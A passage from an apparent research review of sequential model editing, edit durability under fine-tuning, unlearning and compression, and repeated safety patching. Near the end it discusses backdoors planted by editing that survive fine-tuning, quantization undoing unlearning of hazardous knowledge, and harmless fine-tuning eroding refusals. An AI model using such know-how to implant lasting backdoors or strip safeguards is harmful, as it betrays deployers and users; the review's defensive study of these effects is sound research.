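The proposed remedy, REVIVE, works on top of an existing editor. It writes each update as a sum of parts αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ and deletes every part that uses one of the strongest input or output directions. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after 10,000 edits in rounds of 100. NSE is an editor that changes only the neurons most relevant to each fact.

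| Method | CounterFact: paraphrases | CounterFact: similar subjects | zsRE: direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 9.4% | 89.7% | 35.7% |
| MEMIT | 55.0% | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 84.6% | 62.2% | 83.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 56.9% | 52.3% | 90.6% |
| AlphaEdit with REVIVE | 90.1% | 60.2% | 93.4% |
| NSE | 44.4% | 86.1% | 45.6% |
| NSE with REVIVE | 92.3% | 65.7% | 94.4% |

The gains persisted at 20,000 CounterFact edits, where AlphaEdit with REVIVE reached 97.5% efficacy and MEMIT with REVIVE reached 91.9%. REVIVE also helped preserve general abilities, which had collapsed after 3,000 edits with MEMIT alone and after 8,000 with AlphaEdit alone. Models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their original performance after 10,000 edits.

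Deleting the updates to those directions prevented the collapse, which is better evidence than the correlation alone. But REVIVE also limits how large the weights become. In one layer of GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits increased a standard measure of weight size from 106 to 20,947, but only to 163 with REVIVE. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from protecting particular directions and how much from keeping the weights small.

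REVIVE also leaves considerable damage to similar subjects. When it was used with MEMIT, accuracy on them was 62%, compared with 90% before editing and 50% for guessing. Protecting more directions improves this accuracy but makes edits less successful. When Zhang and colleagues raised the protected share of total strength from 10% to 30%, accuracy on similar subjects rose to 72%, while edit efficacy fell from 96% to 89% and success on paraphrases fell from 85% to 68%. Strong protection may be partly blocking new edits, though a test run only after all the edits can't confirm that.

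### Rotating the weights instead of adding to them

*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma et al., 2026) introduces MOSE, which controls the size of the weights more directly. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit add an update to the weight matrix W, whereas MOSE multiplies W by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the layer's outputs without stretching them. The new weights, RW, therefore have exactly the same total size as W. MOSE chooses the R that brings the edited facts closest to their new values while moving the preserved facts as little as possible.

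Xu and colleagues made 4,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, one at a time, and tested them all at the end. MOSE retained 98.9% of the CounterFact edits, compared with 90.2% for AlphaEdit and none for MEMIT or ROME. MOSE also scored higher than AlphaEdit on paraphrases (98.6% to 82.6%) and locality (89.7% to 78.3%). On ConceptEdit, which changes concept definitions instead of single facts, MOSE still led but retained only 78.6% of its edits. Zhang and colleagues report 50–62% for MEMIT instead of zero, but the models in the two studies may be equally broken and the scoring rules different.

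A rotation can't change the length of an output or the angle between two outputs, so if two facts produce the same value in the edited layer, no rotation can separate them. MOSE's high scores suggest that this limitation rarely matters for CounterFact, whose subjects are mostly unrelated. It could matter more for several facts about one person, a case these experiments don't test.

Some of MOSE's advantage also comes from its choice of layers. For each edit, it selects a layer and edits it along with its two neighbours. In a separate test, MOSE did worst with a layer fixed in advance, better when it chose one layer, and best when it edited all three. The comparison with AlphaEdit therefore combines the effects of rotation and layer choice.

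### Medical edits

Editing methods have done worse on medical questions than on the standard datasets. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) edited three models with 3–8 billion weights, using exam questions that each model had answered wrongly. Even a single edit usually corrected the answer less than half of the time. Reported success rates for the same methods on CounterFact and similar datasets were above 90%.

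The researchers then made up to 100 edits in sequence. LoRA had done well on single edits, but its performance fell to nearly zero after 50–100 edits. AlphaEdit declined least. They also tried training the model on an explanation it had written itself from a reference text, instead of the answer alone. These edits lasted better, which fits the finding in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* that giving a reason for a change makes the new answer more stable.

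The damage to general abilities depended heavily on the editor:

| Test, Llama 3.1 8B | No edits | 50 MEMIT edits | 100 MEMIT edits | 100 AlphaEdit edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) | 79.2% | 26.2% | 25.9% | 78.5% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 51.9% | 0% | 0% | 48.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.9% | 0% | 0% | 76.5% |

HellaSwag offers four choices, so 26% accuracy is close to chance. The MEMIT models were producing random punctuation, so a failed medical edit in one of them is not evidence of interference between medical facts in particular.

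AlphaEdit's losses are more informative because the model still worked. After 100 medical edits to Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by 9.5% on other medical questions and by 3.3% on non-medical ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, the medical score fell by 28.3%, while the mathematics score rose slightly. This fits the prediction that edits do the most damage to performance on similar material. A developer who checked only mathematics and everyday reasoning would therefore miss the main damage.

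MEMIT's breaking point varies widely across studies. It came after about 1,400 edits made one at a time on GPT-J, between 1,000 and 2,000 edits made in batches of 100 on Llama 3 8B, and within 50 medical edits on Llama 3.1 8B. The studies edit different facts and change different numbers of them per update, so the number of edits found safe in one study can't be used as a limit for another model.

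### Why a few edits look harmless

Short sequences of edits often show almost no interference, as with the diffusion language model's 100 ROME edits. The strongest directions in Llama 3 8B also hardly moved in the first rounds of MEMIT editing. Both results are consistent with collapse after many more edits.

Suppose each new edit has a 0.1% chance of breaking any given earlier one. After five edits, the first would have a 99.6% chance of still working, and a small test would probably find nothing wrong. After 1,000 edits, its chance would be about 37%. In real models, losses can also speed up as small shifts add up enough to change an answer and the updates get larger.

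A short test is good evidence that a particular pair of edits can coexist, but it can't show how a model will behave after a year of weekly updates, even if each update resembles those in the test.

### Editors that keep changes outside the original weights

If shared weights cause the interference, storing the edits elsewhere might avoid it. GRACE leaves the model's weights unchanged and keeps a table of edits, each with an activation that triggers it and a replacement for that activation. When a new input produces an activation close enough to a stored one, GRACE swaps in the replacement. Adding an entry doesn't rewrite the earlier ones, which removes the usual cause of retroactive interference.

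The difficulty then becomes deciding when an entry applies. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) taught models to name objects from photographs, such as the nadaswaram, a wind instrument. After a single GRACE edit, Qwen3-VL 4B named the object correctly 99.5% of the time when given the original photograph and question. Accuracy fell to 2.4% with a reworded question and 4.6% with a different photograph. GRACE's trigger was so narrow that the edit rarely applied beyond the exact input it was stored for.

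WISE keeps both the original weights and an edited set, and a router chooses between them for each input. After one edit, WISE-T, whose router was trained on text, answered 97.7% of reworded questions and recognised 98.1% of new photographs. But it scored only 38.4% on preserving answers about unrelated images, because it used the edited weights too often. WISE-V, whose router was trained on images, raised that score to 72.9% but was somewhat less successful on new photographs.

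WISE protects the original model when the router works, but edits can still interfere with one another inside the edited weights, and the router must distinguish more cases as edits accumulate. GRACE and WISE therefore fail differently as the number of edits grows, and a stable average score can hide these failures. In Nikandrou and colleagues' tests with up to 250 edits, GRACE and WISE-T became less successful on the edits themselves, but still seemed to hold up well, mainly because they left unrelated answers unchanged.

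### Comparing the earliest and latest edits

Nikandrou and colleagues tested whether old edits fare worse than new ones by comparing the first and last quarters of a sequence on the final Qwen3-VL 4B model. FT-V fine-tunes the part that connects images to the language model, and FT-T fine-tunes the last language layer. DPO changes the same layer as FT-T but also trains the model to prefer the right name to its original mistake.

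| Method | Original question: earliest quarter | Original question: latest quarter | Reworded question: earliest quarter | Reworded question: latest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-V | 8.8% | 53.6% | 6.7% | 43.2% |
| FT-T | 19.2% | 54.4% | 16.0% | 39.2% |
| DPO | 16.8% | 56.8% | 16.8% | 44.0% |
| WISE-T | 29.6% | 24.8% | 28.0% | 26.0% |
| WISE-V | 29.6% | 31.2% | 32.0% | 28.7% |

The three directly tuned models clearly do better on recent edits, as expected from retroactive interference. The exact figures need some caution because the study also reports that the average scores of FT-T and DPO fell to nearly zero at 250 edits, which is hard to reconcile with 54% and 57% for the latest quarter of edits.

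WISE scored low on both old and new edits. Nikandrou and colleagues conclude that its decline does not come from forgetting, and that interference among accumulated edits is a better explanation. The data rule out a bias towards recent edits, but not the loss of edits that once worked.

WISE-T succeeded on 100% of single edits, and the first edits in the sequence were made to a nearly unedited model. Most of them presumably worked at the time, so the final score of 29.6% suggests that many were lost later. The latest edits may have failed because a crowded memory kept them from working. Alternatively, the router may be sending questions about both old and new edits to the wrong weights.

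Testing each edit immediately after it was made, and comparing it with the same edit made to a fresh model, would show whether the latest edits worked at first but were quickly lost, or were blocked from the start.

### What the long benchmarks miss

The tests can make an edit look more useful than it is. Under *teacher forcing*, a common way to score answers of several tokens, the tester supplies the correct beginning of the answer and checks whether the model predicts the next token. If the answer is "New Jersey", the model can get credit for "Jersey" after receiving "New", even if it would have started with "Ohio". The test also stops where the correct answer ends, so it can't detect a model that gives the new answer and then retracts it. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang and colleagues criticised common ways of evaluating edits, and Chen and colleagues cite the paper's finding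 that editing methods fail badly on realistic question answering.

Even without supplied tokens, an edit that succeeds in one format may fail in another. The 2024 study of gradual forgetting found that, after a successful edit in question form on zsRE, models failed to give the same answer in an ordinary sentence about 70% of the time. For example, an edited GPT2-XL answered that Herb Pomeroy attended Harvard, but completed a sentence about his college with "Oxford University". Testing a long sequence of edits only with the original questions could therefore show excellent retention even if users rarely see the edited answers.

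CounterFact's invented facts may also be harder to add than real corrections, because they contradict much of what the model has learned. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 90.6% on zsRE's true answers but only 56.9% on CounterFact paraphrases, close to chance. The two scores use different rules, so false answers may not explain the whole gap.

Invented facts can also leave the right answer undefined. If an edit relabels pictures of a nadaswaram as an oboe, it is unclear what the model should call a real oboe. To avoid this, Nikandrou and colleagues edited the model only on objects it had failed to recognise, and always taught it the true name. Chen and colleagues likewise used real medical questions the model had got wrong.

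CounterFact's subjects are mostly unrelated, which makes interference look milder than it would be in many real products. A company's updates are likely to involve the same people, products and policies repeatedly. Later edits may also change what earlier ones imply. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model is edited to say who the president's wife is, then edited again to reflect a new president. Retaining the first edit unchanged would then produce a wrong answer. QueueEDIT tries to handle such cases by readjusting related earlier edits whenever a new one arrives.

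Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, tested related facts more deliberately by editing facts at different levels of a hierarchy in biology, economics, history and physics, then counting how often the model supported two contradictory statements. Editing often increased contradictions in related parts of the hierarchy. Facts about history were the hardest to change, and accuracy on them sometimes barely moved even with many training examples. An average over all subjects would hide both the contradictions and the difficulty with history.

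A low score at the end of a sequence can come from general damage instead of interference between particular edits. The pattern of failures helps tell them apart. If the model still does well on general tests and new edits work, but old ones stop working, later edits are probably displacing earlier ones. If old edits, new edits and general tests all fail together, the model has collapsed. If old and new edits fail while general abilities survive, as with WISE, the fault may lie in the memory or router that stores and selects the edits.

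Even the first pattern doesn't show which later edit caused the loss. Rerunning a sequence of 10,000 edits once for each edit, with that edit left out, would be impractical, but leaving out a few groups chosen for their overlapping keys or shared subjects would test whether similarity causes the losses.

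## Whether edits survive later fine-tuning, unlearning or compression

Developers usually change an edited model in other ways too, such as by fine-tuning it for a new task, removing hazardous knowledge from it, or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. These changes don't target the edited facts, so any harm they do to the edits is a side effect.

### Fine-tuning an edited model

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. They used MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND to make 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits to GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then fine-tuned the edited models, training either all the weights or only a small set added by LoRA or its variant DoRA. The training data were mostly commonsense questions unrelated to the edits.

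Most combinations lost edits. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, LoRA training reduced success on zsRE from 93.23% to 50.45%. Cheng and colleagues also report larger falls, although they call this one the largest. For example, full fine-tuning reduced success from 97.2% to 18.0% after 100 AlphaEdit edits to GPT2-XL. The table shows zsRE success for 10,000 edits.

| Model and editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
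|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 96.6% | 66.5% | 89.4% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 89.8% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 62.6% | 20.3% | 63.4% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 62.3% | 25.8% | 22.1% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 48.6% | 48.6% | 14.0% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 84.3% | 46.0% | 24.4% |

Full fine-tuning removed the most edits on average, mainly because of losses on Llama 2 and with AlphaEdit on GPT2-XL. In other cases it did almost no harm. With 1,000 MEMIT edits, edit success fell from 99.1% to 98.7% on GPT-J and rose from 77.9% to 81.2% on GPT2-XL.

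Edit survival also depended on the training data. GPT-J kept 89.9% success on 100 MEMIT edits after DoRA training on commonsense questions, but only 75.6% after training on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. HotpotQA is closer to the edited facts than the commonsense questions are, so this fits the prediction that training on material similar to the edits interferes with them more.

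The edits also caused some proactive interference, lowering a model's later score on the fine-tuning task by an average of 6% with LoRA, 7% with DoRA and 15% with full fine-tuning. The drop varied widely between models, and with full fine-tuning it averaged 37% on Llama 2 but zero on GPT2-XL. Thousands of edits can damage a model generally, so the drop may not be specific to the new task.

All four models are small and old by 2026 standards. The researchers also tried a DeepSeek model but dropped it because, after 10,000 edits, only 0.4% of them worked. They expect their findings to hold for other models with the same basic architecture. But full fine-tuning affected GPT-J and Llama 2 very differently, even though they are similar in size, so the exact losses are a poor guide to a current model.

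These experiments are also limited by their use of general-purpose training data. A company's own documents might mention the edited subjects constantly, which could reinforce the edits or interfere with them more. The experiments don't cover other kinds of patch, such as trained refusals, which fine-tuning can also weaken.

### The edit flip ratio and four possible fates

An average score can hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose 90 of 100 edits work before fine-tuning and 80 work afterwards, because 15 stopped working and 5 that had failed began to work. To detect this, Cheng and colleagues introduce the *edit flip ratio*, the share of initially successful edits that fail after fine-tuning. In this example it is 15/90, or 16.7%, although the score fell by only 10 points.

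The highest reported ratio for zsRE is 25.27%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J followed by LoRA. This doesn't fit the success rates in the same run, which fell from 89.8% to 50.0%. If both measures counted the same successes, at least 44% of the working edits must have flipped from success to failure. Another run has a reported ratio of zero, although its success rate fell by 66 percentage points.

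Part of the mismatch probably comes from partial credit for multi-token answers. Success on 100 zsRE edits is sometimes a figure like 99.07%, which would be impossible if each edit either passed or failed. But the CounterFact ratios don't fit either, so the idea behind the measure is more useful than these values.

Each edit can meet one of four fates:

| Fate | Question | Original answer | Intended answer | After editing | After fine-tuning |
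|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Religion of Edwin of Northumbria | Christianity | Islam | Islam | Islam |
| Erased | Where Laurent Cars worked | Paris | Philadelphia | Philadelphia | London |
| Emergent | Native language of Symeon of Polotsk | Russian | French | Russian | French |
| Impossible | Gemma Bosini's voice type | singer | soprano | Au-natural | Au-natural |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits last longer when the new answer is a common word. The answers that lasted in their examples include "English" and "piano", and those that were erased include "Lecanorales", an order of fungi. But "Poland" and "Philadelphia" were also erased, so these few hand-picked examples don't establish the pattern.

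The researchers attribute emergent edits to conflicts within a batch. For example, one edit may make "English" more likely while a second makes it less likely, blocking the first until fine-tuning erases the second. The researchers could test this by making each emergent edit alone in a fresh copy of the model, where it should work immediately.

When fine-tuning erases an edit, the original answer doesn't necessarily return. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, used ROME to change the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple in GPT-2 XL. "Apple" then had a probability of 99.2%. After two epochs of fine-tuning on unrelated web text, the most probable answer was "Intel", and "Microsoft" wasn't in the top three. Across 50 such edits, another answer of the same type usually replaced the lost one.

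Wen and Zhang had removed any text containing the main words of the edited facts from the training data, so it didn't teach the new answers directly. They also tracked 100 facts the model already knew. Editing reduced accuracy on those to about 80%, but later fine-tuning hardly changed it. The edited answers were less durable than these known facts, even though they started with much higher probabilities. A confident answer just after an edit is weak evidence that the edit will last.

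### Why AlphaEdit's edits might be easier to erase

AlphaEdit protects existing knowledge, but its edits survived LoRA fine-tuning less well than MEMIT's in a test of 100 edits on Llama 2. Fine-tuning reduced edit success by 35.4 points with AlphaEdit and by 9.7 points with MEMIT. Cheng and colleagues report the same pattern on the other models they tested, but their figures for GPT2-XL don't consistently support it. After 10,000 edits to that model, LoRA removed 59% of AlphaEdit's success and 68% of MEMIT's.

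Different starting points also explain part of the gap. With 1,000 edits to Llama 2, AlphaEdit fell from 93% to 50% after LoRA and MEMIT fell from 51% to 47%, so the two methods ended up close together.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of AlphaEdit's edits to fine-tuning to *null-space projection*, the step that protects existing knowledge by confining each edit to directions that knowledge barely uses. Fine-tuning can change those directions without raising the loss on its own training examples, so nothing protects the edit.

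This explanation is incomplete, because the lack of a penalty for losing an edit doesn't cause fine-tuning to remove it. According to the linear theory, fine-tuning should barely change an edit if its key doesn't overlap with those of the training examples. Fine-tuning could still disable the edit by changing earlier layers, which would alter the key that reaches the edited layer.

There is also evidence that AlphaEdit's edits don't occupy a separate space. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the default projection removes only a few dozen of the layer's thousands of directions. Turning it off made little difference to edit success, paraphrases or locality, while AlphaEdit's penalty on large updates mattered much more. Making the projection remove more directions improved locality but sharply reduced edit success.

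According to *BetaEdit* (2026), the keys of preserved facts usually have some component in every direction, so no direction is completely unused. AlphaEdit therefore has to treat weakly used directions as empty, and the resulting damage to preserved knowledge grows with the number of edits.

The penalty on large updates suggests a simpler explanation, that fine-tuning erases small edits more easily. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning generally shifted a model's internal activations much more than editing did. The edits that fine-tuning erased had shifted activations less than the edits that survived. This comparison used only 20 prompts of each kind. A direct test would compare AlphaEdit with MEMIT using updates of equal size.

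### Freezing the edited layers

Fine-tuning may preserve an edit stored in a few layers if it leaves those layers out, as it did in Wen and Zhang's experiments on GPT-2 XL. They edited an early layer and then trained only later ones. When they trained only the layers after the 40th of 48, the edited facts lasted as well as the facts the model had already learned. In a separate test, they trained five neighbouring layers at a time, and the edits fared worst when those five were centred on the edited layer.

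Cheng and colleagues report the opposite. They made AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 and then trained all layers, only the edited ones, or only the others:

| CounterFact success | Before fine-tuning | All layers | Only edited layers | Only unedited layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 edits | 96% | 98% | 66% | 72% |
| 1,000 edits | 100% | 90.6% | 57.8% | 60.3% |

Training only the unedited layers apparently removed far more edits than training all layers. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training fewer layers forces larger changes in each.

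But the "all layers" figures are probably wrong. In the paper's main results, LoRA and DoRA left Llama 2 with 66% and 61% success on 100 edits, and 52.4% and 56.9% on 1,000. The layer comparison instead gives 98% and 90.55%, which exactly match the main results for GPT2-XL after DoRA. With the Llama 2 figures, training all the layers removes at least as many edits as training only the unedited ones, so the surprising result disappears.

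Freezing the edited layers failed to protect the edits in this experiment, which conflicts with Wen and Zhang's result. One likely reason is that some of the layers being trained came before the edit. Training those layers changes the edit key, while training only later layers does not. The studies also used different models and editors, and Wen and Zhang made each edit in a separate copy of the model. Freezing every layer up to and including the edited one is the more promising option because it keeps the key unchanged, though it leaves less of the model to learn the new task.

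### Combining editing, unlearning and compression

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested 417 combinations of editing, unlearning and compression, mostly on Llama 3 8B. For each pair of methods, they applied one and then the other, and repeated the test in reverse order. They used two measures:

- *Order-free error* is the failure rate in whichever order works better. It shows whether the two methods can work together at all.
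- *Order sensitivity* is the difference in success between the two orders.

One of their pairs combined 50 MEMIT edits with Wanda, a compression method that sets the least important weights to zero (*pruning*). Editing and then pruning 25% of the weights gave 70.11% edit success, while pruning first gave 94.59%. The order-free error was therefore about 5%, and the order sensitivity about 24 points. MMLU accuracy was 59% either way, so a general test would not have shown the difference.

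That result is fragile, however. The instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 93.93% and 99.10%, and Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B showed almost no order effect. Even on the original model, the effect vanished with heavier pruning, whereas for edits made by ordinary fine-tuning it grew:

| Weights removed | MEMIT, then Wanda | Wanda, then MEMIT | Fine-tuning, then Wanda | Wanda, then fine-tuning |
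|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 70% | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| 45% | 75% | 72% | 65% | 94% |
| 55% | 32% | 37% | 31% | 80% |

The fine-tuning results are better evidence that order matters, because they change steadily with the amount of pruning. When compression came first, the researchers usually had to decompress the model, edit it and compress it again, so those edits also went through compression.

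Whether it is better to edit a model before or after compressing it depends on the methods used. *Quantization* compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. With GPTQ, a quantization method, at 4 bits, edits made by fine-tuning succeeded 79% of the time when editing came first and 44% when quantization came first. With AWQ, another quantization method, they succeeded 95% of the time when editing came first and 99% when quantization did. *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?* (2026) later found that the better order for applying two compression methods depends on how strongly each one compresses the model.

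Kolbeinsson and colleagues recommend compressing first, unlearning second and editing last, but their tests of all three together don't consistently support this order. On the base model, edit success was highest, at 99.5%, when editing came first. On the instruction-tuned model, the two sequences that ended with editing scored 86–87%, while the best sequence, with editing in the middle, reached 99.1%. A developer would therefore have to test the order on their own model.

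### Why compression harms other changes

Pruning can delete weights that carry part of an edit, and quantization can damage the edit by rounding them. *QUAIL* (2026) explains how this rounding can undo unlearning. If the available values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, both values round to 0.4 and the change is lost.

If a weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between two rounding boundaries, and an edit changes it by one-tenth of the gap between them, rounding erases the change 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, the rounded weight moves by a full gap, ten times the intended change. The average change over many weights is therefore about right, but rounding adds noise to the edit, and coarser rounding adds more.

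The editing results fit this account. In tests by Kolbeinsson and colleagues, edits made with all three editing methods still succeeded at least 94% of the time after 8-bit quantization. At 4 bits, success was 91–95% with AWQ but 58–84% with GPTQ, so the quantization method matters as well as the number of bits. AWQ is designed to protect the weights that most affect the model's output.

Unlearning shows a similar pattern. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that 4-bit quantization did the most damage to unlearned versions of Llama 2 7B, while 8-bit results stayed closer to the uncompressed model's. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes a training method for finding weights that still give good unlearning when changed slightly, so that rounding does less harm. With this method,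 unlearning on the same model largely survived 4-bit quantization.

Compression can also partially block a later change. Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activations on hazardous topics. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. RMU alone reduced Llama 3 8B's score from 58% to 29%, and RMU followed by 4-bit GPTQ compression reduced it to 27%. When the model was compressed first, its score after RMU was still about 45%.

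Editing and unlearning were easier to combine. With MEMIT and RMU, edit success was 96–97% and the WMDP score 29–30% in either order. This remained true when both methods changed the same layers, so their compatibility didn't depend on using separate layers. Kolbeinsson and colleagues attribute the compatibility to the methods' precision and the difference between the edited facts and the hazardous material. But with another unlearning method, gradient difference, the success of MEMIT edits varied by 40 points depending on the order.

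### Wanted and unwanted persistence

Developers want their corrections to last, but the same durability would help an attacker. *Position* (2025) gives the example of a bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications. An attacker could plant a *backdoor*, a hidden change that makes the model approve any application containing certain words. If the backdoor survived fine-tuning, every version adapted from that model would contain it.

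Routine fine-tuning does not reliably remove malicious edits. About half of the 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 still worked after LoRA fine-tuning, and an attacker may need only one backdoor to survive. Attackers can also design backdoors to last, and *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests such backdoors through successive rounds of training on harmless data.

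*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removes edits more directly. A single ROME edit is usually among the strongest parts of the edited weight matrix, so the method deletes up to 15 of those parts. It needs no training or knowledge of the edit. At best, it restored the model's original next word for 94% of edits on GPT2-XL, 80% on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and 63% on Qwen2.5-7B. By contrast, when fine-tuning erases an edit, the model often gives an answer that is neither the original nor the edited one.

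Neither approach can distinguish malicious edits from corrections, so both may remove changes the developer wants to keep. However, the developer has a record of the legitimate edits. After fine-tuning, compression or a deliberate attempt to remove hidden edits, the developer can test each correction and reapply any that no longer work.

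## Experiments with successive safety patches and fine-tuning rounds

Developers patch the safety of their models repeatedly, but very few studies apply successive safety patches and then retest the earlier ones. Most studies instead follow safety training with ordinary fine-tuning. A single question can show that a model has lost an edited fact, but a lost refusal is harder to notice because most users never make the requests that would reveal it.

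### Three safety patches in a row

The most direct test is in an appendix to the paper by Arif and colleagues. They patched Llama-2-7B first against toxic text, then against gender bias, and finally against complying with harmful requests. As in their test with two patches, each patch was a learned prefix. They combined the patches in three ways:

- **Sequential:** they trained one prefix further for each new problem.
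- **Stacked:** they trained a new prefix for each problem, froze the earlier ones and attached them all to the input.
- **Merged:** they trained the prefixes separately and averaged them into one.

The table also includes results from the two-patch test. A dash means that the paper's comparison gives no figure.

| Patches | Prompts with a toxic reply | Sentences with gendered words | Harmful requests refused |
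|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66% | 10% |
| Toxicity only | 43% | 70% | – |
| Toxicity and bias, sequential | 58% | 3% | – |
| Toxicity and bias, stacked | 83% | 15% | – |
| All three, sequential | 85% | 18% | 94% |
| All three, stacked | 93% | 22% | 100% |
| All three, merged | 99% | 56% | 8% |

The newest patch worked well, but the oldest had mostly stopped working. With the sequential prefix, the toxic share reached 85% after the refusal patch, leaving only about a quarter of the original improvement. The bias patch also weakened somewhat but kept most of its effect.

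Each new patch seems to override the earlier ones further. However, Arif and colleagues tested only one order, so the toxicity patch may have weakened most because it came first or because its effect is the hardest to keep. The size of the loss is also uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper reports a toxic rate of 12.5% for the toxicity patch alone on the same kind of test, and measured from that figure the loss would be even larger.

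The stacked result is surprising because later training never changed the first prefix. But the model processes all the prefixes together, and the later ones altered its response to the first. Freezing a patch therefore doesn't guarantee that its effect will last, though deleting the later prefixes should restore it.

Merging failed on nearly every measure, and the merged model refused slightly fewer harmful requests than the unpatched one. Averaging the prefixes produces 50 new tokens that no training run has optimized.

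In the two-patch sequential test, the toxic rate was 58% with or without replay, although replay improved the bias score and made the text more fluent. In the three-patch test, the stacked prefixes lost the most even though they used replay. The paper describes sequential runs with and without replay but reports only one set of results, unlabeled.

These results don't support the paper's claim that its patches are composable. A developer can attach several prefixes to one input, but their effects aren't additive. According to the paper's own appendix, current methods can't preserve every earlier safety improvement while adding new ones.

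Defending a model against new attacks also produces a sequence of patches. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) train one model to find new ways around safeguards and another to resist them, over repeated rounds. The attacking model from the first round succeeded 73% of the time against one model with existing defences. A developer would need to test the defending model against first-round attacks as well as the newest ones, because a model that resists the newest attacks may no longer resist the earlier ones.

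### Override by ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can override safety training even when the new data are harmless. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to complete code, summarize German texts and answer science questions. They used LoRA with 5,000 examples per task and tried all six orders of the three tasks. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of 240 harmful requests that the final model complied with.

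| Order of tasks | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 52.1% | 5.8% |
| Code, German, science | 76.2% | 43.3% |
| German, code, science | 74.6% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, German | 73.8% | 33.8% |
| Science, code, German | 62.5% | 27.9% |
| German, science, code | 67.1% | 24.6% |
| Science, German, code | 57.9% | 19.6% |
| Average of the six orders | 68.7% | 33.5% |

Every order left both models less safe than they started. Each task's effect on safety depended on which tasks came before it. On Llama, training on science questions raised the attack success rate by less than 5 points when it came first, but by 13 and 22 points in the two orders where it came last. Code training raised the rate by 25 points when it came first and lowered the rate when it came last. A developer who measured the effect of each task by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model would therefore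 get a poor estimate of the damage from the whole sequence.

Safety can decline even when every fine-tuning round uses the same task. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado split a single set of 5,000 code examples into three rounds, attack success rose by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama.

One round of harmless fine-tuning can be enough to weaken a model's safety training. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on one harmless task. The attack success rate was 66.0% after fine-tuning on school mathematics and 46.4% after code, but only 6.2% after classifying film reviews.

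Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, tested whether safety training is more fragile than other training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on nine pairs of tasks, each with one safety task and one capability task, in both orders. In all nine pairs, training on the second task reduced performance on the first more when the first was the safety task. The average loss was 17.9 points for safety tasks and 3.8 points for capability tasks.

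The safety tasks were narrower than refusing harmful requests. In ToxiGen, the model judges whether a statement about a group of people is toxic. BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped answers. SaFeRDialogues tests whether the model responds well after someone objects to an unsafe remark. The table shows how many points the score on each task fell after training on ARC, CommonsenseQA (CQA) or CommonsenseQA 2.0 (CQA2).

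| Safety task | Loss after ARC | Loss after CQA | Loss after CQA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 6.9 | 4.0 | 38.1 |
| BBQ | 43.5 | 46.9 | 13.5 |
| SaFeRDialogues | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4.4 |

The largest losses occurred when the two tasks had similar formats. BBQ, ARC and CQA all have lettered options, while ToxiGen and CQA2 both have two possible answers. SaFeRDialogues, which requires free-text answers, had the smallest loss. This fits the prediction that similar inputs with different outputs interfere most. Some of the loss may therefore come from mixing up answer formats, so these figures may not predict how much of its refusal behavior a model would lose.

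Ung and colleagues offer a further explanation, based on the shape of the *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces. Near the end of training on the first task, moving the weights by Δθ raises that task's loss by about:

½ ΔθᵀHΔθ

H measures the curvature of the loss in each direction. Forgetting should therefore be worse when training on the first task ends in a sharply curved valley, or when training on the second task moves the weights further. Training on ToxiGen and BBQ ended in sharper valleys than training on the capability tasks. Curvature explained 85% of the variation in average forgetting, which is a strong relationship but is based on only six tasks.

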